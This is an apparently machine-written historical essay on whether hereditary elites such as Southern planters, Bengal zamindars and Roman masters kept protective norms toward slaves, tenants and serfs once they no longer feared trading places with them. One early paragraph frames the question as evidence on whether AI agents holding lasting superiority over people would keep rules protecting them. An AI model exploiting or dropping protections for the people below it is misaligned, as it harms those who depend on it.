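# How Secure Hereditary Elites Treated the People Below Them

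## What counts as a secure hereditary elite, and how its conduct can be judged

A hereditary elite is a group whose members inherit superior rank and which outsiders can rarely enter. Slaveholders in the American South, European aristocrats, the landlords of colonial Bengal, the dominant castes of Indian villages and ruling families in many countries fit this description, some more closely than others. Each held power over a subordinate group, such as slaves, serfs, tenants or lower castes. Many also professed a duty towards those people, for instance to feed them in a famine. If people treat others fairly partly because they might one day be in the same position, what happens to such duties when that prospect is gone?

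### Fairness as insurance

The question depends on a particular account of where fairness comes from. In *The Origins of Fair Play*, the game theorist Binmore (2007) traces it to food sharing. Vampire bats die after a few nights without blood, and a bat that has fed will often regurgitate some for a hungry roostmate, even an unrelated one, if that roostmate has helped it before. Human foragers faced a similar problem. Binmore imagines two of them, Adam and Eve, who look for food separately and have good luck on some days and bad luck on others. When they agree in advance how the lucky one will share, neither knows who that will be, so each wants terms the unlucky one can accept.

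Binmore then argues that people extended this habit to cases where the uncertainty is only imaginary. They judge a bargain by pretending that they might turn out to be the other party, the thought experiment on which the philosopher John Rawls built a theory of justice. Adam and Eve really might change places, but a slaveholder can only pretend that he or she might become the slave, so any fairness the habit produces depends entirely on that pretence.

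Binmore makes a similar point about punishment. Members of a group tend to punish one another lightly, because they, a friend or a relation may be the next to offend. The extreme case is Napoleon's lenient exile on Elba, since any ruler may fall. Comfortable citizens, however, never expect to steal a pizza, and Binmore thinks this is why California could adopt its harsh "three strikes" sentencing law. These examples illustrate the idea but are not evidence for it.

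The prediction under test is that protective norms decay once superiors no longer expect role reversal. A protective norm is a rule or custom that limits harm to subordinates or obliges the elite to help them. Role reversal means that superiors or their descendants become subordinates. A norm decays when it disappears, when nobody enforces it, or when superiors reinterpret it until it no longer restricts or obliges them. The elite then exploits its subordinates, taking labour or goods from people who cannot refuse, on terms they would reject if they could.

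The strong may be restrained by their subordinates' power to leave or resist, as well as by the prospect of role reversal. In *The evolution of fairness norms*, an essay on Binmore's theory, the economist Seabright (2006) suggested that the farming societies between the foragers and modern industry may have held such unequal ideas of justice partly because many of them were slave economies, and "Slaves cannot walk away from the social contract". Subordinates with no hope of becoming masters may still be able to run away, work slowly or burn a barn, and a master who knows this has a reason for restraint. A society in which subordinates kept some of that power is therefore a weaker test of the prediction than one in which they had lost it.

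Those who doubt the prediction usually appeal to paternalism, religion or sympathy. Paternalism is an arrangement in which superiors claim obedience and labour and owe care in return, on terms they mostly set themselves. Religion can attach a penalty to cruelty that applies even if the elite's fortunes on earth never change. Sympathy can restrain people without any penalty, and Seabright considers the evidence overwhelming that people do not care only about themselves and their kin. Some economists add that restraint can be self-interested. An elite with a long time horizon, meaning one that counts gains and losses far ahead, may look after its workers as it looks after its land, especially where replacing a worker who dies or flees is expensive.

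Some writers on AI care about the question because they expect AI agents that could hold lasting superiority over people and would have no reason to fear changing places with them. How human elites behaved in the most similar position is some indirect evidence about whether such agents would keep rules that protect people.

### Degrees of security

Secure status is rank that its holders expect to keep and pass on to their heirs, with little risk from revolt, rivals, the state or ruin. Historians can usually establish whether a family kept its land, but much less often whether it expected to.

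The four threats also affect an elite's conduct in different ways. An elite that fears revolt may treat its subordinates better or police them more harshly. A rival family may compete for their loyalty, which gives the elite a reason to please them. A landlord who fears the tax collector or a creditor has no such reason, and may demand more from his tenants to raise cash. It would therefore be a mistake to rank elites on a single scale from secure to insecure and expect kindness to vary along it.

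Bengal's landlords, the zamindars, faced all four threats. In 1793 the East India Company, which then governed the province, made them absolute owners of their land and fixed their taxes for ever under the Permanent Settlement. Few elites have held a safer title in law, but the Company auctioned the land of any owner who failed to pay on time. Islam (1973), in *The Permanent Settlement and the Landed Interest in Bengal*, followed the eleven greatest families, which together controlled about 51 per cent of the province's landed property. Eight of them collapsed within seven years. The Rajas of Burdwan lost about a sixth of their territory but later bought enough land to make up the loss, and only two families were unharmed.

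Other dangers came later or more slowly. According to Islam's entry *Permanent Settlement, The* in the encyclopaedia Banglapedia, peasants in several parts of eastern Bengal formed alliances against their landlords in the 1870s and early 1880s, while divided inheritances, lawsuits and extravagance gradually weakened the estates. One newly rich family, the Pal Chowdhuris of Ranaghat, was ruined by a court battle that lasted into the 1840s and was popularly believed to have begun over a goat.

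American planters kept their position better, but far from perfectly. The historian Jonathan Wiener looked for the largest landholders of five Alabama counties in successive censuses and found that 47 per cent persisted through the 1850s and 43 per cent through the 1860s, the decade in which the Civil War ended slavery. Dupont and Rosenbloom (2022) note in *Wealth mobility in the United States* that such counts cannot distinguish planters who went bankrupt from those who moved to better land. Their earlier search, which covered the whole country, found that fewer than 28 per cent of the richest 5 per cent of southerners in 1870 had been in the top 5 per cent ten years before, against 40 per cent in the North.

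In the 1950s the anthropologist M. N. Srinivas developed the idea of the dominant caste in India. He looked for a caste that owned much of a village's farmland, had many members and stood fairly high in ritual rank. Few castes had all three. A caste could be high in rank but poor and small, or large but poor and low in rank.

A family can lose its fortune without any risk of changing places with the people below it, and that risk matters more for the prediction than the turnover of estates. A planter who lost all his land became a poorer white man, not a slave. According to a review of the historian David Brion Davis in The New York Review of Books, masters in Greece, Rome and medieval Europe did not justify slavery by race, and many freed slaves merged into the free population. In the New World, colour marked former slaves and was a substantial barrier to humane treatment. Judged by the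 risk of role reversal, the planters were among the most secure elites on record.

### Four outcomes

General verdicts on how well or badly an elite behaved tend to dissolve on inspection. A reviewer of Eugene Genovese's history of American slavery, in The Spectator's *Marks of woe?*, called "quality of life" a slippery notion, because in Genovese's hands it took in food, living conditions and treatment by the owners, among much else. An elite may do well by one of these and badly by another. Four outcomes are worth keeping apart:

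- Violence covers beating, killing, confinement and the threat of them. Both what the law allowed and how often it happened matter. A Bengal regulation of 1799, for example, let landlords hold tenants in fetters until they paid their arrears.
- Subsistence in bad years is the test of any claim to care. Many elites could afford generosity after a good harvest. The question is who ate after a flood or a drought, and whether the sick and the old ate at all. Patronage, a lasting personal tie in which a patron gives help and protection for labour, loyalty or deference, stands or falls largely on this point.
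- Safety of body and family includes freedom from sexual abuse and from work that destroys health, and the power to keep a household together. A master who never used a whip could still sell a child.
- Claims that subordinates can enforce are those that hold when the superior does not feel like honouring them. They often depend on outside enforcement, which is protection by a power the local elite does not control, such as a crown, court or church.

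A case from Bengal shows why enforceable claims need a separate heading. Islam reprints an 1811 report of it by the collector, or chief British revenue officer, of Nadia district. The brother of a blacksmith named Seeboo rented a stretch of riverbank from the man who leased the village's rents. The leaseholder was to receive two-thirds of whatever the land produced. Because the river fell too slowly, the brother could sow only a quarter of the land. The leaseholder took the entire crop from that quarter, then demanded 80 rupees more for what the other three-quarters might have yielded. With a police officer's help, he seized the brother's ploughs and Seeboo's cattle and sheep.

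Seeboo happened to work for the collector, who sent him to court. The court ordered the animals' release, but only if Seeboo first deposited the sum in dispute. He did not have it, and his neighbours were too frightened of the leaseholder to lend it. When the collector offered to put up the money on condition that the brothers sued for damages, the leaseholder returned the property and talked them into dropping the matter. Even with the collector's support, they did not dare to sue. They later explained that the leaseholder could have had a village spy denounce them as criminals, and that they might then have sat in jail for years without a trial.

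According to Banglapedia, the Rent Act of 1859 took away landlords' power to compel tenants to appear before them over arrears, but landlords continued to summon and torture tenants.

### Three traps in the evidence

Elites, or the governments above them, wrote most of the records. Seeboo's story survives because the man he worked for was an official who filed reports. Even Bengal's landlords left few records, since most families threw away their accounts once they no longer needed them, and Islam had to reconstruct their affairs largely from the files of a colonial administration concerned mainly with revenue. Law codes are records of this kind too, and they can mislead in either direction. An essay in The New York Review of Books criticised scholars for relying on the law alone, which did not recognise slave marriages, to conclude that American slaves had no family life to speak of, despite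 abundant evidence to the contrary. A statute that promised slaves good treatment would be equally poor evidence of how they were treated.

A planter's letters may be sincere and still be poor evidence of what he did when a slave ran away or a debt fell due. The long argument over southern paternalism shows how easily kind words can be mistaken for kind treatment. Genovese, the historian most closely associated with the idea, did not regard paternalism as benevolence. In a passage that three of his defenders quoted in The New York Review of Books in 1988, he traced it to "the necessity to discipline and morally justify a system of exploitation" and held that it encouraged cruelty and hatred as well as affection. The historian Michael Kazin replied that Genovese still idealised the planters at times, and that few slaves would have shared so high an opinion of their masters. Many historians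 took up the paternalist picture of the masters from the 1970s. Another reviewer in The New York Review of Books observed that, beginning around 1990, Michael Tadman's work on the slave trade, Norrece T. Jones's on the control of slaves and Wilma King's on slave children drew attention back to the most brutal parts of the system.

The hardest problem to avoid is that secure and insecure elites also differ in other ways. The textbook *US History Colonial Era to Civil War* distinguishes the gentry of the Upper South, whose families had lived with slavery for generations, from the planter elite of the Deep South. Comparing how the two groups treated their slaves would not isolate the effect of long-settled rank on conduct, because the two regions also differed in crops, climate and markets.

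Bengal has a subtler example. Landlords who let their land to permanent leaseholders, who often sublet it in turn, mostly escaped the auctions. Banglapedia reports that cultivators paid the heaviest rents where these layers of leaseholders were most numerous. This doesn't show that secure landlords charge more, because each layer took its own cut, and those cuts alone might explain the high rents.

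One way round this problem is a natural experiment, a historical event or accident that changed one condition for some people and not others, so the two groups can be compared. Suppose a government gives hereditary title to the landlords of one district but, through an administrative accident, not to those in the next. If the districts were alike beforehand, a later difference in rents or violence probably comes from the title. The American Civil War is a natural experiment on wealth, because emancipation abolished property in slaves but not other kinds of property. Economists used census records to follow household heads and their sons through the war and its aftermath. According to VoxEU's *The intergenerational effects of a large wealth shock*, the families of wealthy slaveholders lost a great deal but regained their economic status within a generation, so rank can be more secure than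 the property that seems to support it.

The method works only if the people affected by the event did not already differ from the others in ways that matter. Bengal's auctions do not meet that condition. The government wanted the great estates broken up, and several of the families that fell were already deep in debt. Almost all the heads of the ruined houses were also in their teens when the sale laws came into full force, while adults ran the three that survived. Islam does not conclude that older heads would have saved the others, since official policy and the families' own troubles worked against them anyway. So a change in how a landlord treated his tenants after an auction is, by itself, little evidence of the effect of security.

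## Arguments that security softens or hardens rule

Historians cannot tell from the auctions in Bengal how security affected rule, and they have no agreed theory of what effect to expect. Some writers argue from feeling, asking whether a master who cannot lose his position will still feel pity or fear. These arguments mostly lead to the conclusion that security hardens rule. Others argue from interest, asking whether an owner who expects to keep his property will look after it, and these arguments mostly lead to the conclusion that security softens rule. There are exceptions on both sides.

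### Seneca's warning to masters

The idea that masters should be kind because they might one day be slaves is at least as old as imperial Rome. In *On Master and Slave*, a letter to his friend Lucilius, the philosopher Seneca described rich men who gorged at dinner while their slaves stood by all night, hungry and silent, and were whipped for a cough or a sneeze. He advised Lucilius: "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your betters." Lucilius might object that he had no master, Seneca wrote, but he was still young and might yet have one. Hecuba, queen of Troy, and Croesus, king of Lydia, had both become captives. After the massacres of Marius's day, one young man of distinguished birth became a shepherd and another looked after a cottage. A slave could also rise. Seneca had seen the former master of Callistus, who had once sold him along with the worthless slaves, queue at Callistus's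 door and be shut out while others went in.

Another argument in the letter applies even if master and slave never change places. Romans had a saying that a man has as many enemies as he has slaves, and Seneca thought masters made these enemies by their own harshness. In a different letter, translated on the website Roman Letters, he pointed out that every slave has power over his master's life, because anyone who despises his own life can take someone else's. He thought angry slaves had killed as many people as angry kings had.

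Neither argument has any force for a master who is safe from both misfortune and his own household. Seneca could only remind such a master that slaves come from the same stock, breathe the same air and die the same death as he does. He seems to have doubted that this was enough, since he went straight on to Marius. He also thought safety was bad for people. Kings, he wrote, fly into a rage as though someone had injured them, although their rank protects them from injury, and then use the supposed injury as an excuse to hurt others.

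Rome fits the insurance argument poorly. Free Romans could see free people become slaves and slaves become free, yet Seneca called them excessively haughty, cruel and insulting towards their slaves. The small risk of enslavement evidently did not restrain them much, perhaps because few thought about it without a philosopher's prompting. If so, for masters who ran no such risk, like the planters of the American South, security may have removed less restraint than the argument suggests.

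### Hume on creatures who cannot resist

The Scottish philosopher David Hume imagined subordinates with no power in *Of Justice*, part of a book on morals published in 1751. He believed that the rules of justice, by which he mostly meant property and promises, exist because they are useful to people who live together, and he tested this by picturing conditions in which they would be useless. Nobody would bother with property if nature supplied everything in abundance, and nobody would respect it in a shipwreck. He then imagined a species of rational creatures living among us who were too weak in body and mind ever to resist us or make us feel their resentment.

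Hume wrote that we would be "bound, by the laws of humanity, to give gentle usage" to creatures too weak to resist us, but would owe them no justice. They could own nothing, since they would have to hand over whatever we wanted, and only our compassion would restrain us. They might eat well and suffer few beatings, but they would have no claim they could enforce. His reasoning therefore leads to a more exact prediction than a general decline in treatment. As subordinates lose the power to resist, they should first lose the claims they can enforce, while kindness could last longer because it never depended on their power.

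Hume's one historical example is gloomier. Europeans, he wrote, were so superior to the "barbarous Indians" that they were tempted to imagine themselves in this position, and they threw off humanity as well as justice. His wording suggests he thought they overestimated their superiority, but they still behaved like people who believe nobody can ever call them to account. Hume did see one way out for the weak. Men in many nations had reduced women to something like slavery and were strong enough to keep them there, but women could usually break up the men's alliance by winning over individual men. Slaves and serfs who lived apart from their masters had little chance of doing the same.

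Baier (1980), in *Hume on Resentment*, noted that Hume had not required rough equality of power in his earlier *Treatise*, and argued that thinking about men and women led him to add this condition. She also raised the difficulty that the powerless can have rights under rules other people agreed on, as children often do under rules that adults make among themselves. Her charitable reading of Hume is that the weak cannot depend on such rules. A secure elite might then keep its protective norms for generations, but its subordinates could do nothing if it stopped.

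### Tocqueville on sympathy within a caste

Hume assumed that the strong could feel compassion for the weak, but Alexis de Tocqueville, a French aristocrat who had toured the United States, doubted it. In the part of *Democracy in America* published in 1840, he argued that people pity those whose feelings they can imagine as their own. In an aristocracy, he wrote, each class has its own opinions, manners and way of life, and its members "scarcely believe that they belong to the same human race" as everyone else.

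His main evidence is a letter that Madame de Sévigné, a French noblewoman, wrote to her daughter in October 1675, when the authorities were punishing the common people of Brittany for revolting against a new tax. She reports that Rennes had to raise 100,000 écus within a day or soldiers would collect double. The authorities had emptied a whole street and forbidden anyone to shelter its residents on pain of death, so old men, children and women who had just given birth were wandering out of the city in tears. Executioners had broken a fiddler on the wheel for starting the disorder and displayed his quartered body at the four corners of the town. She calls this a fine example to other provinces, which will learn to respect their governors and not throw stones into their gardens. Then she turns to a friend's visit and the enchanting weather. In another letter she jokes that only one person a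 week now dies on the wheel, and that a hanging seems quite refreshing.

Madame de Sévigné joked in her letters about the punishment of rebels in Brittany, but Tocqueville insisted that she was not cruel. He said she loved her children, felt for her friends and treated her own servants and vassals kindly. One person's jokes are thin evidence about a class, and irony is hard to judge from such a distance. Still, her case suggests that a master's kindness at home is not a reliable sign of how he would treat subordinates he did not know.

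Tocqueville argued that a feudal lord who thought himself a different kind of being from his serfs still believed that duty and honour obliged him to defend those who lived on his land, even at the risk of his life. The obligation came from the rules of feudal society, not from pity, so it covered only the lord's own people. This is a serious argument that protective norms can last even when rulers have no prospect of trading places with the people they rule. Honour depends on the opinion of other nobles, so a lord who abandoned his people could lose it even if the serfs were helpless. But the duty to defend serfs against outsiders did not stop a lord from taking their labour, and Tocqueville thought mutual obligation lasted only as long as the feudal tie did.

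Tocqueville even gave secure rank some credit for good manners. Where birth alone decides a person's place, "he does not seek to rise, he does not fear to sink", and people of different castes can talk without strain when they happen to meet. He thought the English, whose upper class was open to new money, were always on guard against intruders. This is one of the few arguments for security based on feeling, though easy conversation requires no sacrifice from an aristocrat.

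Tocqueville thought the physical condition of American slaves was perhaps less severe than that of slaves in any European colony in the New World. Yet he also thought their masters felt little compassion for them, because they saw slavery as profitable and as an evil that did not affect them. If he was right on both points, something other than sympathy kept these slaves in better condition, probably their owners' self-interest.

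### Adam Smith on free masters and frightened masters

In *Lectures on Jurisprudence*, which survives as notes that students took at Glasgow in the 1760s, Adam Smith made two claims that appear to contradict each other. He said that slaves fare worst under free governments, where nobody can call their masters to account, and also in rich countries, where masters live in dread of their slaves. Together, the claims seem to imply that masters are cruel whether or not they are secure.

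The argument about free governments is that lawmakers in a republic own slaves and so pass only laws that strengthen masters, while a king loses nothing by protecting slaves and may gain by weakening his nobles. Smith used this argument in *An Inquiry into the Nature and Causes of the Wealth of Nations* (1776) to explain why, as he believed, French sugar planters managed their slaves better than English ones. A magistrate who protected a slave was interfering with the master's property. In an English colony he would hardly dare, because the master might sit in the assembly or vote for someone who did. French officials interfered with everyone's property anyway. Smith thought their protection also led masters to despise their slaves less and treat them more gently, which made the slaves more faithful and intelligent workers. He contrasted this with countries where the master is "perfectly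 free and secure".

Smith's favourite case was Vedius Pollio, a rich Roman who ordered his servants to cut up a slave and feed him to the fish for a minor fault. The emperor Augustus was present and made Pollio free every slave he owned. In the lectures, Smith estimated Pollio's loss at £40,000 to £50,000 in the money of Smith's day. He added that no magistrate under the republic would have had the authority to protect the slave, let alone punish the master.

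The claim about rich countries is that wealth lets masters keep so many slaves that the free population feels in danger. Smith put the ratio in such countries at ten or more slaves for every free person, far above modern estimates for Rome. After a Roman was murdered in his own house, the authorities condemned all 400 of his slaves, and a senator defended the executions by arguing that no one would otherwise be safe. In the West Indies, planters punished slaves for the least disturbance by hanging them from iron collars, in which they took six or seven days to starve.

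Both claims can hold because they concern different dangers. Smith's secure master is safe from the magistrate, and his frightened master is afraid of the slaves. A Roman senator or a Jamaican planter was both at once. Outside enforcement should soften a master, since he can escape a king's punishment only by behaving better, but fear of revolt may harden him, since he can try to prevent a revolt by terror. Terror is also easier when no magistrate restrains him.

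Quiet resistance can still protect the weak. Slow work or an escape costs the owner money that executions cannot recover, so he may gain by making concessions. An armed rising threatens his life, and he may think that a few public executions will deter it.

Smith had few clear examples of masters with nothing to fear from either side, but his account of sympathy, in which we feel most for those who resemble us, suggests how they would behave. He thought a small farmer in North America worked and ate with his slave and saw him as a friend and partner. A rich West Indian planter never did the slave's work, and a nobleman hardly regarded his servant as the same kind of being. A master with nothing to fear would therefore be kind if he was poor and close to his slaves, and hard if he was rich and remote, as long-established elites usually are. Pack and Dimand (1996), in *Slavery, Adam Smith's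 Economic Vision and the Invisible Hand*, reasoned that on this account North American masters would have grown crueller as they grew richer. They also found the same link between wealth and harshness in the work of Smith's student John Millar.

AdamSmithWorks' *Adam Smith on Slavery* (2019) described another obstacle to sympathy. In Smith's moral theory, people who sympathise with a victim come to share the victim's resentment of whoever did the harm. A master who sympathised with his slaves would therefore have to resent himself. It is more comfortable to find reasons why they deserve to be slaves, and an elite that has exploited people for generations has had a long time to develop such reasons.

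The evidence for these arguments is weak. The West Indian planters were richer than the North Americans, more heavily outnumbered and further removed from field labour, and they grew a different crop, so we cannot tell from the comparison which difference mattered. Smith claimed that no absolute monarchy had ever been in danger from its slaves, but in the ninth century the Zanj rebels of southern Iraq, many of them slaves, fought the Abbasid caliphs for fourteen years. He also wrote in 1776 that the officials of absolute governments behaved worst in distant provinces, where complaints rarely reached the king, which counts against his confidence in French colonial magistrates. A crown could also restrain masters only where they obeyed it. An essay by Garrett, in *Gew gaws, baubles, frivolous objects, and trinkets*, recalls Smith's remark that slavery took hold in Spanish America because Columbus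 and Cortés ignored the orders of Ferdinand and Isabella.

### The stationary bandit

Economists who think that security softens rule usually argue from the ruler's self-interest, not his sympathy. Olson (1993), in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, compared a roving bandit, who robs a village and moves on, with a stationary bandit, who settles down and robs the same people every year through taxes. The roving bandit has no reason to leave anything behind, but the stationary bandit wants his victims to plant crops again, so he takes only part of what they have and protects them from other bandits. McGuire and Olson (1996), in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, turned this idea into a mathematical theory.

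Suppose that if the ruler takes nothing, a territory produces 100 units more than its people need to survive. As he takes more, people work and invest less. If he takes a share t, the surplus is 100(1 − t), his revenue is 100t(1 − t), and his subjects keep the rest.

| Ruler's share | Output | Ruler receives | Subjects keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 25% | 75 | 18.75 | 56.25 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
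| 75% | 25 | 18.75 | 6.25 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A ruler who expects to stay in power for many years takes half of each harvest, because no other share brings in more year after year. If the harvest is 50, his subjects keep 25. A ruler who is about to leave gains more by seizing all 50, which his subjects grew expecting to keep half.

The same numbers show how secure a ruler must be before he holds back. Suppose that nobody produces a surplus again after such a seizure. The ruler can then take 50 once, or 25 in every year that he survives. If p is his chance of still being in power a year later, the yearly takings are worth 25/(1 − p) in total, which is more than 50 whenever p is above one half. So a ruler who thinks he has a better than even chance of surviving each year will take half. Security beyond that point does not benefit his subjects, because a ruler who is 60 per cent sure of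 surviving the year and one who is 99 per cent sure both take half.

Olson applied similar reasoning to property. A ruler gains by confiscating anything worth more than the tax it would bring him during his remaining time in power. An ox worth 10 whose work brings him 2 a year in tax is worth taking if he expects to last less than five years. A stationary bandit may even spend money on his subjects. At a tax rate of one half, a canal that costs 10 and raises output by 30 brings him 15, so he builds it. He doesn't build one that raises output by only 15, because it would bring him 7.5, even though he and his subjects together would gain.

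These incentives limit what a secure ruler takes, but they give him no reason to care about his subjects. Suppose he takes 50 per cent of an output of 50. If lowering his share to 40 per cent would raise output to 60, he would lose 1 and his subjects would gain 11. He keeps the higher share because he gives their gain no weight. He also has no reason to feed people whose future taxes will not repay the cost, such as the old or the incurably sick.

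McGuire and Olson also proved that a majority that earns its living in the market takes less than an autocrat, because heavy taxes reduce its own earnings. The same logic applies to any ruling group. In the example, rulers who earned a fifth of the territory's market income would choose a tax of 37.5 per cent, and rulers who earned half would choose none. Elites that lived mainly on rents or other people's labour had much less of this incentive to restrain themselves.

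The restraint also depends on subjects being able to choose how hard they work. A slaveholder with overseers and whips can get some labour out of people who keep nothing. If output fell only half as fast as the ruler's share t rose, so that output equalled 100(1 − t/2), his revenue would keep rising until t = 1, and even a ruler who expected to stay for ever would take everything above subsistence. Olson's argument therefore fits landlords with independent tenants much better than slaveholders.

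Olson (1994), in *Dictadura, democracia y desarrollo*, a Spanish version of his article, names uncertainty over succession as one reason autocracies rarely perform well for more than a generation. If he is right, hereditary rank should help, because a settled rule of inheritance removes some of that uncertainty and gives a ruler a stake in what happens after his death. Dourado, in *An Olsonian puzzle*, states the general prediction that, other things equal, autocrats who feel secure should tax less and invest more in public goods than those who fear removal. This can be tested where governments granted hereditary title to some landlords and refused it to others.

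One objection is that many rulers do not maximise revenue. Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) gives Stalin and Mao as examples of stationary bandits who did not. Smith described a motive that could explain such behaviour in hereditary elites. Scottish law had bound coal miners to their employers since 1606, and he thought the owners would make more money if they freed the miners and hired them for wages. He told his students that the owners would never agree to this, because people love to command and hate having to bargain with those they consider beneath them. Parliament began to free the miners twelve years later, so he was too pessimistic about the law at least. Garrett reads this love of domination as a wish for others to obey, which may lead to brutality but need not. A secure elite can accept a smaller income in return for obedience, but an elite that needs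 all its income cannot.

### What a worker costs to replace

A stationary bandit taxes people who mostly run their own lives. Slaveholders and lords with bound labourers also decided how hard people worked, and so how fast to wear them out. Under the replacement rule, driving someone harder is profitable when the yearly gain exceeds the added yearly risk of death multiplied by the replacement cost. That cost includes the price of a new worker, the training and the work lost in the meantime.

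Suppose that longer hours in the field earn an owner an extra 4 a year from each enslaved worker and raise the worker's chance of dying that year by 3 percentage points. If a replacement costs 40, the expected loss is 0.03 × 40, or 1.2, so the owner gains 2.8 per worker by imposing the longer hours. If a replacement costs 150, the expected loss is 4.5, and he loses 0.5. He breaks even at a replacement cost of about 133. The same owner, with no change in character or religion, would impose the deadlier hours at a price of 40 but not at 150. Historians can use Caribbean slave prices to check whether owners behaved this way.

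Security affects the calculation because it decides who bears the loss. An indebted owner facing the higher price might have an even chance of losing the estate to a creditor before he has to replace anyone. A replacement cost of 150 then counts as only 75 to him, the expected loss falls to 2.25, and driving people harder is profitable again. An overseer on a short contract, or a leaseholder like those who collected rents in Bengal, has even less reason to consider deaths that happen after he leaves. A high replacement cost therefore has its full effect only when the owner's title is secure. Where replacements are cheap, however, even the most secure owner has no reason of this kind to spare anyone. The same is true of a landlord with free tenants when land is scarce, since a dozen families may be waiting for any vacant holding.

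Even a high replacement cost gives an owner no reason to avoid a flogging that hurts a slave without crippling him. It also does nothing to protect a slave who can no longer work, because the owner has no need to replace him. Smith told his students that Cato, a Roman whom everyone admired for his strict morals, turned out old and diseased slaves to die and admitted it without shame. Other masters left the dying on an island in the Tiber, which was said to be white with their bones. Whether or not these stories are accurate, an owner who cared only about replacement cost would behave this way.

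### Elites that are neither safe nor doomed

In both Olson's argument and the replacement rule, a longer horizon is good for subordinates, or at least harmless. *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2006) gives a reason to expect a less regular pattern. Its model concerns rulers deciding whether to allow development, such as new technology or better institutions. Development raises revenue, but it also upsets the existing order and makes it easier for a rival to take over.

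Suppose, for illustration, that power is worth 100 to a ruler and that railways and factories would bring him an immediate gain of 10. If he is so entrenched that they raise his risk of losing power only from 1 to 3 per cent, his expected loss is 2 and he allows them. If he faces serious rivals and they raise the risk from 20 to 45 per cent, his expected loss is 25 and he blocks them. If he will very probably fall anyway and they raise the risk from 90 to 92 per cent, his expected loss is 2 and he allows them. In the full model, rulers who face strong competition also have to allow development because their subjects would otherwise prefer a rival. Acemoglu and Robinson used this argument to explain why landed aristocracies blocked industry in nineteenth-century Russia and Austria-Hungary, while Britain and Germany industrialised.

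The effect of extra security therefore depends on how secure an elite already is. A contested elite that becomes moderately secure may begin to obstruct roads and schools, while a moderately secure elite that becomes unassailable may stop doing so. But the model concerns growth, which can leave subordinates no better protected. An unassailable landlord, for example, may welcome a railway and still evict his tenants to make way for it.

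### Where the arguments part ways

Kind treatment by a secure elite is compatible with most of these arguments, and so is cruelty. They are easier to separate when something changes that should push conduct in opposite directions. The clearest cases are these:

| What changes | Reason to expect better treatment | Reason to expect worse treatment |
|---|---|---|
| A family gains hereditary title to land it held only for a time | Olson: it has more to gain from prosperous tenants | Binmore: it has less reason to imagine itself in their place |
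| Subordinates become better able to rebel | Hume: superiors must take account of their resentment | Smith: frightened masters turn to terror |
| A crown gains the power to punish masters and to dispossess them | Smith: magistrates can protect slaves | Olson: masters who may lose their estates take what they can |
| A dependant becomes too old to work | Tocqueville: a lord's honour binds him to his own people | The replacement rule: there is nothing left to preserve |

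The timing of changes in an owner's conduct can also help show what restrains him. If it is self-interest, his conduct should change soon after prices or the length of his tenure change. Restraint based on honour or religion should change much more slowly and hold even when it costs him money. Old and disabled dependants are the most informative case, because almost every argument from self-interest implies that a secure master would abandon them. If masters regularly fed people who would never work again, with no court to compel them and nobody's good opinion at stake, sympathy or belief was probably part of the reason.

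## Laws, religious duties and customs that were meant to restrain masters and lords

Some governments ordered masters to feed people who would never work again. In 1685 Louis XIV of France issued the Code Noir, or Black Code, for his Caribbean colonies. According to the National Park Service's *Transcription of "The Code Noir" (The Black Code)*, masters had to feed and care for slaves disabled by age or sickness, curable or not. If a master abandoned such a slave, a hospital was to take the slave in and charge the master six sols a day.

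An order like this is good evidence that somebody at Versailles knew masters were abandoning old and sick slaves and wanted them to stop. The wording does not show whether masters obeyed, but later events sometimes give a clue. Havana's authorities issued 175 regulations on slaves and free black people between 1550 and 1699, a third of them about runaways, which suggests that slaves kept running away. Cuban planters later fought to stop the publication of a fairly mild royal slave code of 1789, so they probably expected officials to enforce it. A rule's force also depended on who could punish a breach and whether the people it protected could complain to anyone.

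### Roman emperors and cruel owners

The custom of leaving dying slaves on an island in the Tiber led to one of the earliest Roman limits on owners. The biographer Suetonius reports that the emperor Claudius declared such slaves free and barred their owners from reclaiming any who recovered. An owner who killed a sick slave to avoid this was to be charged with murder. Owners lost little by obeying the edict, since it freed only slaves they had already abandoned and did not require anyone to feed them.

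*Roman Law*, an abridged translation of the textbook that the emperor Justinian issued in 533, contains two rulings by Antoninus Pius, who reigned from 138 to 161. Under the first ruling, an owner who killed his own slave without cause was to be punished as if he had killed someone else's. Under the second, when slaves fled to a temple or a statue of the emperor, the governor was to look into their complaints and, if the owner had been too harsh, make him sell them.

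Roman slaves could invoke Antoninus Pius's rule against cruelty themselves if they could reach a statue of the emperor, which was easier for a cook in a town than for a field hand on a remote estate. A slave who succeeded was sold to a new owner, and the old owner received the money. Antoninus assured governors that masters' power should remain intact and that protecting slaves from cruelty was in the masters' own interest. He may have believed this, or he may have thought it the best way to persuade slaveholders to accept the rule.

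Few cases of enforcement survive. The emperor Hadrian banished a woman named Umbricia for five years for treating her slaves atrociously on trivial grounds, but she may have been an exception. The protection against killing later shrank. Constantine, the first Christian emperor, ruled in 319 that an owner was not guilty of murder if a slave died after being beaten with rods or kept in chains, but was guilty if he had used a weapon or poison. A few years later he told judges not to inquire into the owner's intentions when a slave died from a beating meant as correction. Killing a slave without cause remained a crime, but most owners who killed a slave could now claim that they had been correcting him.

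### The Code Noir in Saint-Domingue

The Code Noir allowed masters to chain slaves and beat them with rods or straps, but not to torture or mutilate them. Royal officers were to prosecute masters who killed slaves. The code also barred the separate sale of a husband, wife and young children who belonged to the same master. But its punishments for slaves were savage. A slave who struck his master in the face was to die, and a runaway who stayed away for a month was to lose his ears.

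On paper, slaves could complain about their masters. Under the Louisiana version of the Code Noir (translated into English in Palmer 2019, *The Code Noir of 1724*), a slave whose master did not provide food and clothing could petition the public prosecutor, who then had to pursue the master without charging a fee. The same applied to barbarous treatment. The Caribbean version had a similar article. But slaves could not be parties to a lawsuit, judges could not treat their testimony as proof, and the judges who heard appeals were often planters themselves.

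*Prosecuting Torture* (Ghachem 2011) found only four prosecutions under these rules in Saint-Domingue, the colony that became Haiti, apart from the case it was studying. In 1724 a court fined a master and imprisoned him for three months for burning a woman's feet and legs so badly that she died. In 1726 a court sent a slave driver to the galleys for three years for killing a slave in a fit of anger. The harshest sentence was the galleys for life, given to a colonist who had cut the throats of two captured runaways. Records of other cases may be lost, because the crown periodically ordered officials to destroy the records of slaves' criminal trials. Even so, four is very few for a colony where about half of the Africans who landed died within three to five years (*Across Oceans and Revolutions*), though disease would have killed many of them under any master.

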